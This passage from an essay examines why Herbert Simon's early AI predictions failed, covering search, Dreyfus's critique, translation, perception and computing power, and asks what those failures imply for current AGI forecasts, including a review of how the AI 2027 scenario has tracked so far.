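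By Simon's own account, machines could not do all the work a person can do. He also overstated how much of a professor's work they could do. Caduceus could suggest a diagnosis, but no program in 1985 could teach a course, supervise a student and sit on a committee. In 1997 he and Munakata still judged that computers were "far behind people in performing in complex everyday environments".

The gap in desk work has narrowed greatly since then. Current models write software, draft reports and prove theorems, none of which Caduceus could have attempted. They are less reliable on long projects, and they do not learn a job over months as a new employee does. Physical work, such as repairing a roof, is further from being automated, as Simon expected in 1983.

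### Simon's own verdicts

Simon never accepted that his predictions had failed. In 1994 he told Stewart that three of the four had come true on time and that he was wrong only about chess, "by a factor of four". He said it would take forty years instead of ten, which pointed to 1997, the year Deep Blue won. This forecast was good, but it was much easier to make than the original because by 1994 he could see how strong the programs were.

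Simon's score of three out of four depends on how he remembered the predictions. He left out the requirement that the theorem be new, and he required only that the music be interesting. None of the predictions, as he worded them in 1957, had clearly come true by the deadline.

Deep Blue's victory didn't make Simon more cautious. When the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

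Simon gave a different defence to Hans Berliner, a chess expert who later studied under him and Newell. In a memoir on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Berliner recalls that he laughed at the chess prediction because he had read about the program behind it and saw nothing close to master-level play. When he brought it up in later years, Simon always said that such predictions were important because they galvanised a field towards its goals. That may be true, and Berliner himself went on to write chess programs, but a prediction can inspire researchers whether or not its date is right. In 1957 Simon had offered his dates as what he expected from the speed of research, and those expectations were wrong.

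## Why did the early predictions fail?

Simon's predictions failed mainly because methods that worked on small, tidy problems did not work on large or untidy ones. People have argued ever since about why. Some blame the computers, which were extremely slow by later standards, while others think Simon and Newell misunderstood what thinking is. Later successes in chess, translation and image recognition offer a way to test these explanations.

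### Combinatorial explosion

In a typical chess position, a player has about 35 legal moves. The simplest way for a program to look ahead is to try every move, then every reply to each of those moves, and so on. If it looks four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, it has 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 lines of play to consider, or about 1.5 million. If it looks ten moves ahead, it has about 2.8 million billion. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

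Around the time of Simon's address, Alex Bernstein and his colleagues wrote a chess program for the IBM 704. According to the Computer History Museum's *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958), the machine examined 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or about six a second. At that speed, it would have needed three days to choose a single move by searching every line four moves deep.

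Bernstein's program therefore pruned its search, ignoring most of the possibilities. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it considered only the seven most plausible moves in each position. That gives 7 positions after one move, 49 after two, 343 after three and 2,401 after four, which add up to the 2,800 that the machine examined.

The table below compares the IBM 704 with Deep Blue, which examined about 100 million positions a second. The times are rough and include only the position at the end of each line of play.

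| Moves considered per position | Moves ahead | Lines | IBM 704 | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4 | 1.5 million | 3 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 35 | 10 | 2.8 million billion | 15 million years | 10 months |
| 7 | 4 | 2,401 | 7 minutes | Almost instant |
| 7 | 10 | 282 million | 18 months | 3 seconds |

If a chess program considers seven moves in each position instead of 35, a ten-move search becomes almost ten million times smaller, but the program may discard the best move. If it keeps the best move in nine positions out of ten, it has only about a 35% chance of keeping all ten moves of the best line. A crude rule for choosing plausible moves will usually discard a queen sacrifice, because the sacrifice looks terrible until one sees what follows.

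From the late 1950s, programmers developed a safer method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that at worst leaves the game level. It then tries another move and finds that the opponent could reply by winning a rook. It can reject the second move without checking any other replies, because that one is enough to rule it out. If the program always happened to try the best moves first, a full ten-move search would shrink to about 105 million final positions. Deep Blue could examine that many in a second, while the IBM 704 would have taken seven months. The work still grows exponentially, because looking two moves further ahead multiplies it by 35.

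Deep Blue was about 17 million times as fast as the IBM 704. Without pruning, that extra speed would have let a program look fewer than five moves further ahead.

This is why success on small problems was a poor guide to larger ones. In 1956, a program at the Los Alamos laboratory played simplified chess on a six-by-six board. In *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1988, a reprint of their 1958 paper), Newell, Shaw and Simon describe how it explored every continuation two moves deep for each side. It took about 12 minutes a move and could beat weak players, according to the UC Irvine course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997). On a full board, a computer ten times as fast would have looked less than one move further ahead.

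Logic Theorist's record was misleading for another reason. Simon credited its 38 proofs to heuristics, but *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) points out that the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that used no heuristics and proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. The theorems came from a simple part of logic in which a mechanical procedure can settle any statement. For example, one can check "p or not p" by supposing first that p is true and then that it is false. Each additional letter doubles the number of checks, so a statement with three letters needs eight and one with 30 needs more than a billion. Much of mathematics has no such procedure. Logic Theorist's success on these theorems was therefore weak evidence that heuristics would lead a computer to an important new theorem.

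The board game Go is a good test of how much the combinatorial explosion explains. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead gives nearly four billion possible sequences. For almost two decades after Deep Blue's win, no program could beat the best Go players. Then, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals, 4–1. Its neural networks had learned from human games and from games against itself which moves were worth considering and which positions were good, so it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. The explosion was a real obstacle, but a program can overcome it by learning which moves to examine, and nobody in 1957 knew how to write a program that could do this at a champion's level.

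### Dreyfus and the tree-climber

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who lost to Mac Hack, believed that digital computers would never know where to look. Brey (2001) recounts that the Rand Corporation, where his brother Stuart worked, recruited Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research. His report compared the researchers to alchemists, who were so encouraged by distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

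Dreyfus found that game playing, problem solving and translation all followed the same pattern of early success, great optimism and then unexpected difficulties. One of his examples is Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which proved that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The proof was already in the work of Pappus, who lived around AD 300, but a reviewer, W. R. Ashby, praised it as one that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so.

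Two other AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The climber is nearer the moon, but he will never get there by climbing. Dreyfus later called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy.

The comparison shows that early progress can be misleading, but not that AI's early progress was misleading. To show that, Dreyfus needed a reason to think that the early programs lacked something that more of the same work could not supply. He found one in a record of a chess player thinking aloud, which Simon had used as evidence that people search as programs do. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus called noticing the piece "zeroing in" and working through the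 moves "counting out".

Simon could say that the player had found the undefended piece by a fast, unconscious search. If that search was so good, Dreyfus asked, why didn't it continue until it had found the best move? If it wasn't, why would doing the same thing consciously, and far more slowly, be an improvement? He concluded that noticing must be a different process, in which a player's vague awareness of the whole board makes one area stand out.

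Dreyfus also argued that nobody could spell out what such a player knows. To define "danger" for a program, a programmer would have to consider whether an opposing piece attacks the piece, whether another piece defends it, what each side would lose in an exchange and who has the initiative. Some of these factors depend on which pieces are in danger, so a complete definition would be circular. Dreyfus held that people avoid this problem because they make an idea only as precise as the situation requires.

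On these grounds Dreyfus predicted that digital computers would make little progress in complex games such as chess, and none in understanding everyday language or recognising varied and distorted patterns. He thought those last two tasks would need an entirely different sort of machine. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he extended the argument to everyday life, arguing that people mostly rely on skills that come from having a body, needs and a culture, such as recognising a face or sensing how close to stand to someone. Researchers had assumed that formal rules could capture all these skills, and he thought they had treated a hypothesis as an axiom.

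Simon dismissed Dreyfus's 1965 paper as "garbage" and resented that Rand had put its name on it. A more useful answer came from an experiment that he and the psychologist William Chase published in 1973. They showed chess players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon inferred that masters have learned to recognise tens of thousands of familiar patterns. Simon could now explain noticing without relying on rapid unconscious search, because a player could recognise a pattern and recall how to respond. Dreyfus had been right that search alone could not explain good chess, but the experiment gave no reason to think that a computer could not store patterns too.

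Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote the most detailed reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess when he should have asked how well different computers could play. In Papert's view, Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Dreyfus had also, he thought, taken one program's failure to solve a problem as proof that no program could solve it.

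Dreyfus also got his arithmetic wrong. He said checkers programs succeeded because one could explore every possibility in checkers up to twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven in checkers and 30 in chess, and showed that even with five legal moves per turn, a twenty-move search would have kept a fast computer busy for centuries. With seven, Deep Blue would need about 25 years. The two games therefore differed in degree, and Dreyfus had no good reason to put them in separate classes.

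Later events support Papert on chess. Deep Blue did not need a perfect definition of danger. If a piece is in danger, a deep enough search will usually find the moves that lead to its loss, so a fairly crude way of scoring positions can be enough. AlphaGo is even stronger evidence against Dreyfus's conclusion, though it fits his description of how people play. Its networks do something like zeroing in, and they run on digital computers.

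### What a translator has to know

Machine translation had one of the most promising beginnings in AI. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Some of the researchers expected to solve the problem within about five years. Dreyfus reports that five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on such research by 1964.

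The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, explained in 1960 why he no longer believed in it. He wrote that the early problems researchers had solved were "indeed many but just the simplest ones". His example of a hard one was translating "The box was in the pen" when it follows a description of a little boy looking for his toy box and finally finding it.

A translator putting "The box was in the pen" into French has to choose between *stylo*, a pen for writing, and *parc*, a playpen. A dictionary lists both, and grammar doesn't help, since both are nouns and either could follow "in the". The translator chooses *parc* by knowing that a toy box is much too big to fit inside a writing pen but fits easily inside a playpen. If the sentence were "The pen was in the box", size would no longer rule out the writing pen, which would become the likelier meaning.

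A programmer could add a rule that a container must be bigger than its contents, along with the usual sizes of pens and boxes. But understanding "The pig was in the pen" requires knowing that farmers keep pigs in enclosures, and other sentences require facts about money, weather or what embarrasses people. Bar-Hillel thought a good translation program would need something like a universal encyclopedia, and he thought the idea of supplying one was absurd.

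In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of American experts chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, published its report on machine translation. The committee found it slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and saw no immediate prospect of a useful system. It recommended supporting basic research in linguistics and tools to help human translators. The US government then withdrew most of its money from machine translation for many years.

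ALPAC judged costs as well as science. It found no shortage of human translators, so even a moderately good program would have had trouble competing with them. Its findings therefore concerned what the government should fund in 1966, and didn't show that machine translation was impossible.

If missing knowledge was the whole problem, supplying that knowledge should have solved it. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as explicit statements that a computer could reason with. Over the following decades, his team entered millions of them. Cyc could draw some impressive conclusions, but it could never read ordinary text as people do.

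Language models have been far more successful. They translate sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly, including new ones with other ambiguous words. Nobody had to give them a rule about pens, because they learned the relevant regularities from a vast amount of text. So Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes a great deal of everyday knowledge, but wrong to assume that people would have to write it all down. Dreyfus was also wrong to list translating a natural language among the tasks for which there could be no digital program.

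### Seeing and moving

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, recommended chess as a starting point because its permitted moves and goal are sharply defined. A chess program also receives the position as a list of pieces and squares, whereas a robot looking at a real board would first have to find the pieces among the shadows and reflections. Early programs like Simon's left this step out.

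Researchers greatly underestimated how hard artificial intelligence would be. In 1966 Papert proposed that a group of students at MIT spend the summer building a significant part of a visual system that would separate objects from their background and eventually name them. Useful programs that could name objects in ordinary photographs did not appear until more than forty years later.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec had met this difficulty with his own robot, the Stanford Cart. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs without help, but took about five hours because it stopped roughly every metre for ten to fifteen minutes to process its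 camera images.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die, so human brains do it extremely well without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it, which is partly why they find it hard. How difficult a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it will be for a machine.

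If this is right, it explains much of why the prediction that machines would do "any work that a man can do" failed. Simon's evidence came from logic and games, where people work slowly and computers have an advantage. Most jobs also require seeing, handling things or understanding what another person means. This explains less about why the chess and theorem predictions failed, since playing chess and proving theorems require none of these abilities.

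### The funding cuts

By the early 1970s, governments were losing patience. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he found useful work in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but he was scathing about the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. He thought researchers had repeatedly underestimated the combinatorial explosion. The council then cut its support for AI, and serious research continued at only a few British universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also reduced its funding for open-ended AI research in the mid-1970s.

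These cuts can't explain why the ten-year predictions failed, because ALPAC reported only a year before the 1967 deadline and Lighthill more than five years after it. They may have slowed work towards the twenty-year prediction. Funding returned in the 1980s, when companies invested heavily in expert systems and Japan's government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its Fifth Generation computer project, but neither effort came close to general intelligence.

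### A wrong theory or slow computers?

Moravec thought the early researchers had not had enough computing power. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated how much they would have needed, starting with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so he scaled up by weight and rounded to 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

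AI researchers in the 1970s typically had computers that performed about a million instructions a second. By Moravec's estimates, that was a thousand times too slow to match the retina and 100 million times too slow to match the whole brain. He got the brain figure by scaling up from the retina by weight, which is crude because the rest of the brain may work quite differently. But even if that figure is 1,000 times too high, the computers were still far too slow.

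However, more computing power has not yet given robots the all-round physical skill of a child. A single modern AI chip can perform more than 1,000 trillion simple operations a second, over ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain. This doesn't quite refute him, because his figure is for running a finished mind, and developing one may take vastly more computation. But someone still has to find the right program or a way for the machine to learn it.

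The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the argument from computing power more precise in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This approach is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually stalls, and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes theirs. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computers get faster. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

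Image recognition fits his argument well. Researchers had experimented with simple neural networks since the 1950s, and by 1986 they had a practical way to train networks with several layers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered such a network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to label photographs. It had learned from 1.2 million examples. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry, which relied on visual features that people had designed. Training took less than a week on two graphics processors. The IBM 704, which could do around 12,000 additions a second, would have needed more than a million years for the same training.

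Computing power can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet's rivals also had access to modern computers and got much worse results. Faster hardware would not have enabled the General Problem Solver to recognise a cat, because a person had to describe every new subject for it. In a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks added that people were still contributing their own insight. Researchers had to come up with the idea of applying the same detectors all over an image, which helps networks like AlexNet recognise a cat wherever it appears.

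Simon and Newell's theory was that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. They stated it in full in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). A physical symbol system, as they define it, contains physical patterns called symbols, expressions made up of symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. In a travel-planning program, for example, one expression might designate the airport and another the process of booking a taxi.

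Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that any such system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence, and that nothing else can. They stressed that this was a claim about the world and could be false. They separately hypothesised that such systems solve problems by heuristic search.

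They cited programs that played games, solved puzzles and handled some language as evidence that symbols are sufficient for intelligence, and successful computer models of human problem solving as evidence that symbols are necessary for it. They also cited the lack of any rival theory that explained in comparable detail how intelligence might work. They blamed slow progress on the modest resources the field had received and said that no limits had yet become apparent.

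Neural networks have removed that last piece of evidence, because they are a detailed rival to the symbolic approach. A trained network has no expression for "playpen" that a programmer could find and edit, as they could in a symbolic program. Its knowledge of playpens is spread over a huge number of parameters that it also uses for other things. Such systems now translate, recognise objects and write programs much better than any purely symbolic system did. That is strong evidence against the practical advice that many researchers took from Newell and Simon, to write down the symbols and rules that people seem to think with.

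It is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself. The networks run on ordinary computers, and Newell and Simon say their definition of a physical symbol system bears "a strong family resemblance to all general purpose computers". If a neural network on such a computer became generally intelligent, one could argue that a physical symbol system had done it. But this defence makes the hypothesis almost empty. Newell and Simon insisted that it made a definite claim about how an intelligent system is organised, going well beyond the familiar point that a computer can carry out any computation someone can specify.

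The claim that symbols are necessary is harder to settle. Language models read and write words, often work through problems in written steps and can run ordinary programs as tools, all of which involve symbols. Researchers may also find that networks build something like symbols internally. There is no clear counterexample yet, because no neural network is accepted by everyone as generally intelligent.

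Dreyfus could likewise fairly say that a network's arithmetic is not a set of rules about danger or playpens, so its success supports his view that people can't write such rules down. This is the best part of his case. But in 1965 he also claimed that digital computers could not do these things, and they now do many of them.

Dreyfus and Moravec were answering somewhat different questions. Simon was overconfident because his theory made a handful of small programs look like the beginnings of a general mind. But even with a better theory, his predictions would not have come true on time. No computer in the world could have trained AlphaGo or AlexNet by 1967, even if Simon had been given the design in 1957.

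## Do past failures show that today's forecasts are wrong too?

People who doubt that AGI is near often bring up Simon's missed deadlines. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. Experts have long said that AGI was about twenty years away.
2. They were wrong.
3. Today's forecasters are like them in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore, today's forecasts deserve little weight.

Researchers have collected enough old predictions to check the claims about history, and those claims are only partly true. It is harder to judge whether today's forecasters resemble Simon. Even if they do, readers can give their forecasts little weight without concluding that the forecasts are false.

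### Was AGI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now called MIRI) had found in the literature. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range. This sometimes took judgement, since "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline.

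They used the dates to test two popular sayings. The first is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the expected death. They found more support for the second saying, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years, given in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones, or 36% of the total. But nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

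The paper became known for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. In the column for how each person had reached their prediction, 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the paper. The label apparently meant that a prediction relied on expert intuition rather than a model or an argument. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, had entries both with and without the label, so the paper was partly comparing experts with themselves. Sotala (2016), also in a piece titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

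Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of work people did:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but in it AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. This may be because they knew more about AGI, or because people who think it is far off seldom choose to work on it.

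AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, also cleaned up the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out duplicates, survey results, statements that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. After a few additions, it contained 65 predictions. The median prediction put AI 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it sooner than that. The chance of this would have been less than 2% if the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, so the early optimism was real, at least among people who published a date.

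Those people were not a fair sample of experts. AI Impacts found that survey respondents give dates roughly a decade later than similar people do in public statements, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early publications on AI made no forecast, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one.

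Muehlhauser also read several histories of the field to see how long the optimism lasted. He thinks it peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts talked about expecting human-level AI in the medium term. The collection has only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said human-level AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years".

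Muehlhauser concludes that a second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell. Senior researchers tried to restrain it, and in 1984, near the height of the boom, they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues what might follow if expectations rose too high. Some prominent experts promised AGI within twenty years until about 1970, and others did from the 1990s onwards, so it is wrong to claim that experts have promised this continuously since the 1950s.

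### How many of them were wrong?

When Armstrong and Sotala wrote their paper, only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed. At least half were for 2030 or later, so nobody can say yet whether those were right.

The 15 failed predictions had much the same spread of forecast lengths as the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2011, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, as have the ten- and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year prediction from 2000. Half of these six failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine predictions. Failed predictions should therefore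 be shorter on average than the whole collection even if forecasters' habits never change, so if both have the same spread, the habits have probably changed.

A better test is to compare old and new predictions directly. AI Impacts did this and found that forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI in about the same number of years. This is some evidence that they were not responding to what had happened in the meantime.

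Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at long-range forecasts on many subjects and found that they were often too imprecise to be judged right or wrong. Simon's claim about a "visible future" is similarly imprecise. The early optimists who gave dates were wrong, but they are a small group, so their failures are weak evidence of how accurate experts in general have been.

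### Are today's forecasters like Simon?

The early forecasts failed partly because computers were slow and programmers had to write down all the information a program used. Both problems have largely gone away. Robots are still much worse than people at physical work, but this matters only if AGI has to do it.

Early researchers were also misled about large, untidy problems by their success on small, tidy ones. The same may well be happening today, because benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are usually tidy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point about RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. Its tasks have clear feedback and few things going on at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from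 inside OpenAI and Google. He finds today's AI impressive, but says the research tasks it can manage at those companies are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Expecting too much from benchmark results is a milder form of Simon's mistake, since today's systems do useful work at those companies, while Logic Theorist proved theorems that people had already proved.

It is also unclear whether AGI requires new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through hard work and money, from "insight". People can predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. People who forecast that AGI will arrive once computers reach a certain power assume that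 it needs only grind, and their forecasts are only as good as the case for that assumption. Simon made it based on a few programs. Forecasters who extrapolate from scaling also make it, with years of measured progress to support them, but their dates could be far too early if continual learning needs a new idea.

Forecasting AGI is also the kind of task experts usually do badly. They do best when similar problems recur and they soon find out whether they were right. But AGI will arrive at most once, and Simon had to wait ten years to learn that he was wrong about chess. In a study of five famous AI predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. Today's forecasters at least get some practice, because many predict benchmark scores and company revenues a year or two ahead and then check the results.

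Muehlhauser guesses that Dreyfus's 1965 paper would have persuaded him at the time that the early optimism was mistaken, though he can't be sure. He reads Dreyfus more charitably than most AI researchers did. He thinks that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. If Muehlhauser is right, a careful reader in 1965 could have doubted Simon's dates because of specific weaknesses in the programs, without needing a long record of failed forecasts. Someone who doubts today's dates should likewise be able to say what today's systems lack.

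### Failures before success

Anyone who dismissed Simon's 1994 forecast for chess because his first one had failed would have been surprised three years later, when a computer beat the world champion. Every forecast that named an earlier date had to fail, because that win had not happened yet. Likewise, if AGI were going to arrive in 2030, every forecast that named an earlier date would fail.

Past failures alone are no reason to lower an estimate that didn't rely on forecasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman ignores all forecasters and gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. She then learns that every forecast of AGI by 2026 has failed. Those forecasts would have failed whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2090, so their failure doesn't make either date more likely, and she should stay at 20%.

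Past failures do affect how far she should trust forecasters who now say that AGI is near. Suppose she starts by trusting them, and thinks there is a 90% chance they would say this if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. Out of 100 cases like hers, AGI would be near in 20, and the forecasters would say so in 18 of them. It would not be near in the other 80, but they would still say it was in eight of those. They would therefore be right in 18 of the 26 cases where they say AGI is near, so her probability that it is near rises from 20% to 69%.

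Now she reads about Simon and decides that forecasters are much too ready to say that AGI is near.

| Chance they say "near" when it is not | False alarms in 80 cases | Her probability after hearing "near" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 69% |
| 60% | 48 | 27% |
| 90% | 72 | 20% |

In the last row, the forecasters are equally likely to say "near" whether or not AGI is near, so she learns nothing from them and her estimate returns to 20%. A bad record can make a forecast useless as evidence, but it can't lower her estimate below what it would have been without the forecast. Her estimate would fall below 20% only if the forecasters were more likely to say "near" when AGI is far off than when it is near.

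A sceptic could reply that the 20% is too high, because seventy years without AGI suggest that it is very hard to build. That is reasonable, but how much those years should lower an estimate depends on what one believed at the start. Suppose someone in 1960 thought AGI was equally likely to be an easy problem, with a 50% chance of being solved each decade, or a hard one, with a 5% chance. By 2020, after six decades without success, they would think the easy version very unlikely, and their estimate of the chance of AGI in the next decade would have dropped from 27.5% to about 6%.

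Someone else in 1960 might have been sure that AGI would come by 2060, once there was enough computing power, but had no idea when before then. If all ten decades seemed equally likely, each had a 10% chance. By 2020, six decades had passed without AGI and four were left, so the chance for the next decade had gone up to 25%.

Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median forecast about twenty years away. She could answer "in twenty years" in both 1990 and 2010 without having ignored any evidence. AI Impacts makes this point in general terms, so it doesn't treat the similarity of old and new predictions as strong evidence against forecasters.

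### Forecasts that were too cautious

Simon expected too much too soon, but many recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

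This looks like an error of several years, though the test was small. A reader commented under the institute's article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points, and later sets may be harder. Still, the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, at about two problems out of 15.

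The institute found the same thing in a larger exercise. In 2022 it asked 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), about future risks and technology. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. But they expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, so the forecasters were not simply pessimistic about technology.

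The direction of the errors has also varied by kind of AI. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* finds that text generation and coding improved faster than experts had predicted, while game playing and robotics improved more slowly.

Even enthusiasts have sometimes been too cautious. In an AI Digest survey reported by Epoch AI, 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, very close to the actual 40.7%. They were too optimistic about a benchmark of real software problems, expecting 88% when the best score was about 81%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

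None of these results is a forecast of AGI. A person can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that AGI is decades away, if high scores turn out to be weaker evidence of general intelligence than they seem. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected AGI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year doesn't show who is right about the next twenty years.

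### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The best-known recent forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

Early in 2026 some of them compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the expected pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on the same benchmark of software problems would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers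 were on schedule.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, so they had some freedom in choosing the method. They got 65% by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but they rejected this because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. By either method, progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but correcting for this does not move its dates very far. At 65% of the pace, the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, or from the middle of 2028 to the middle of 2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

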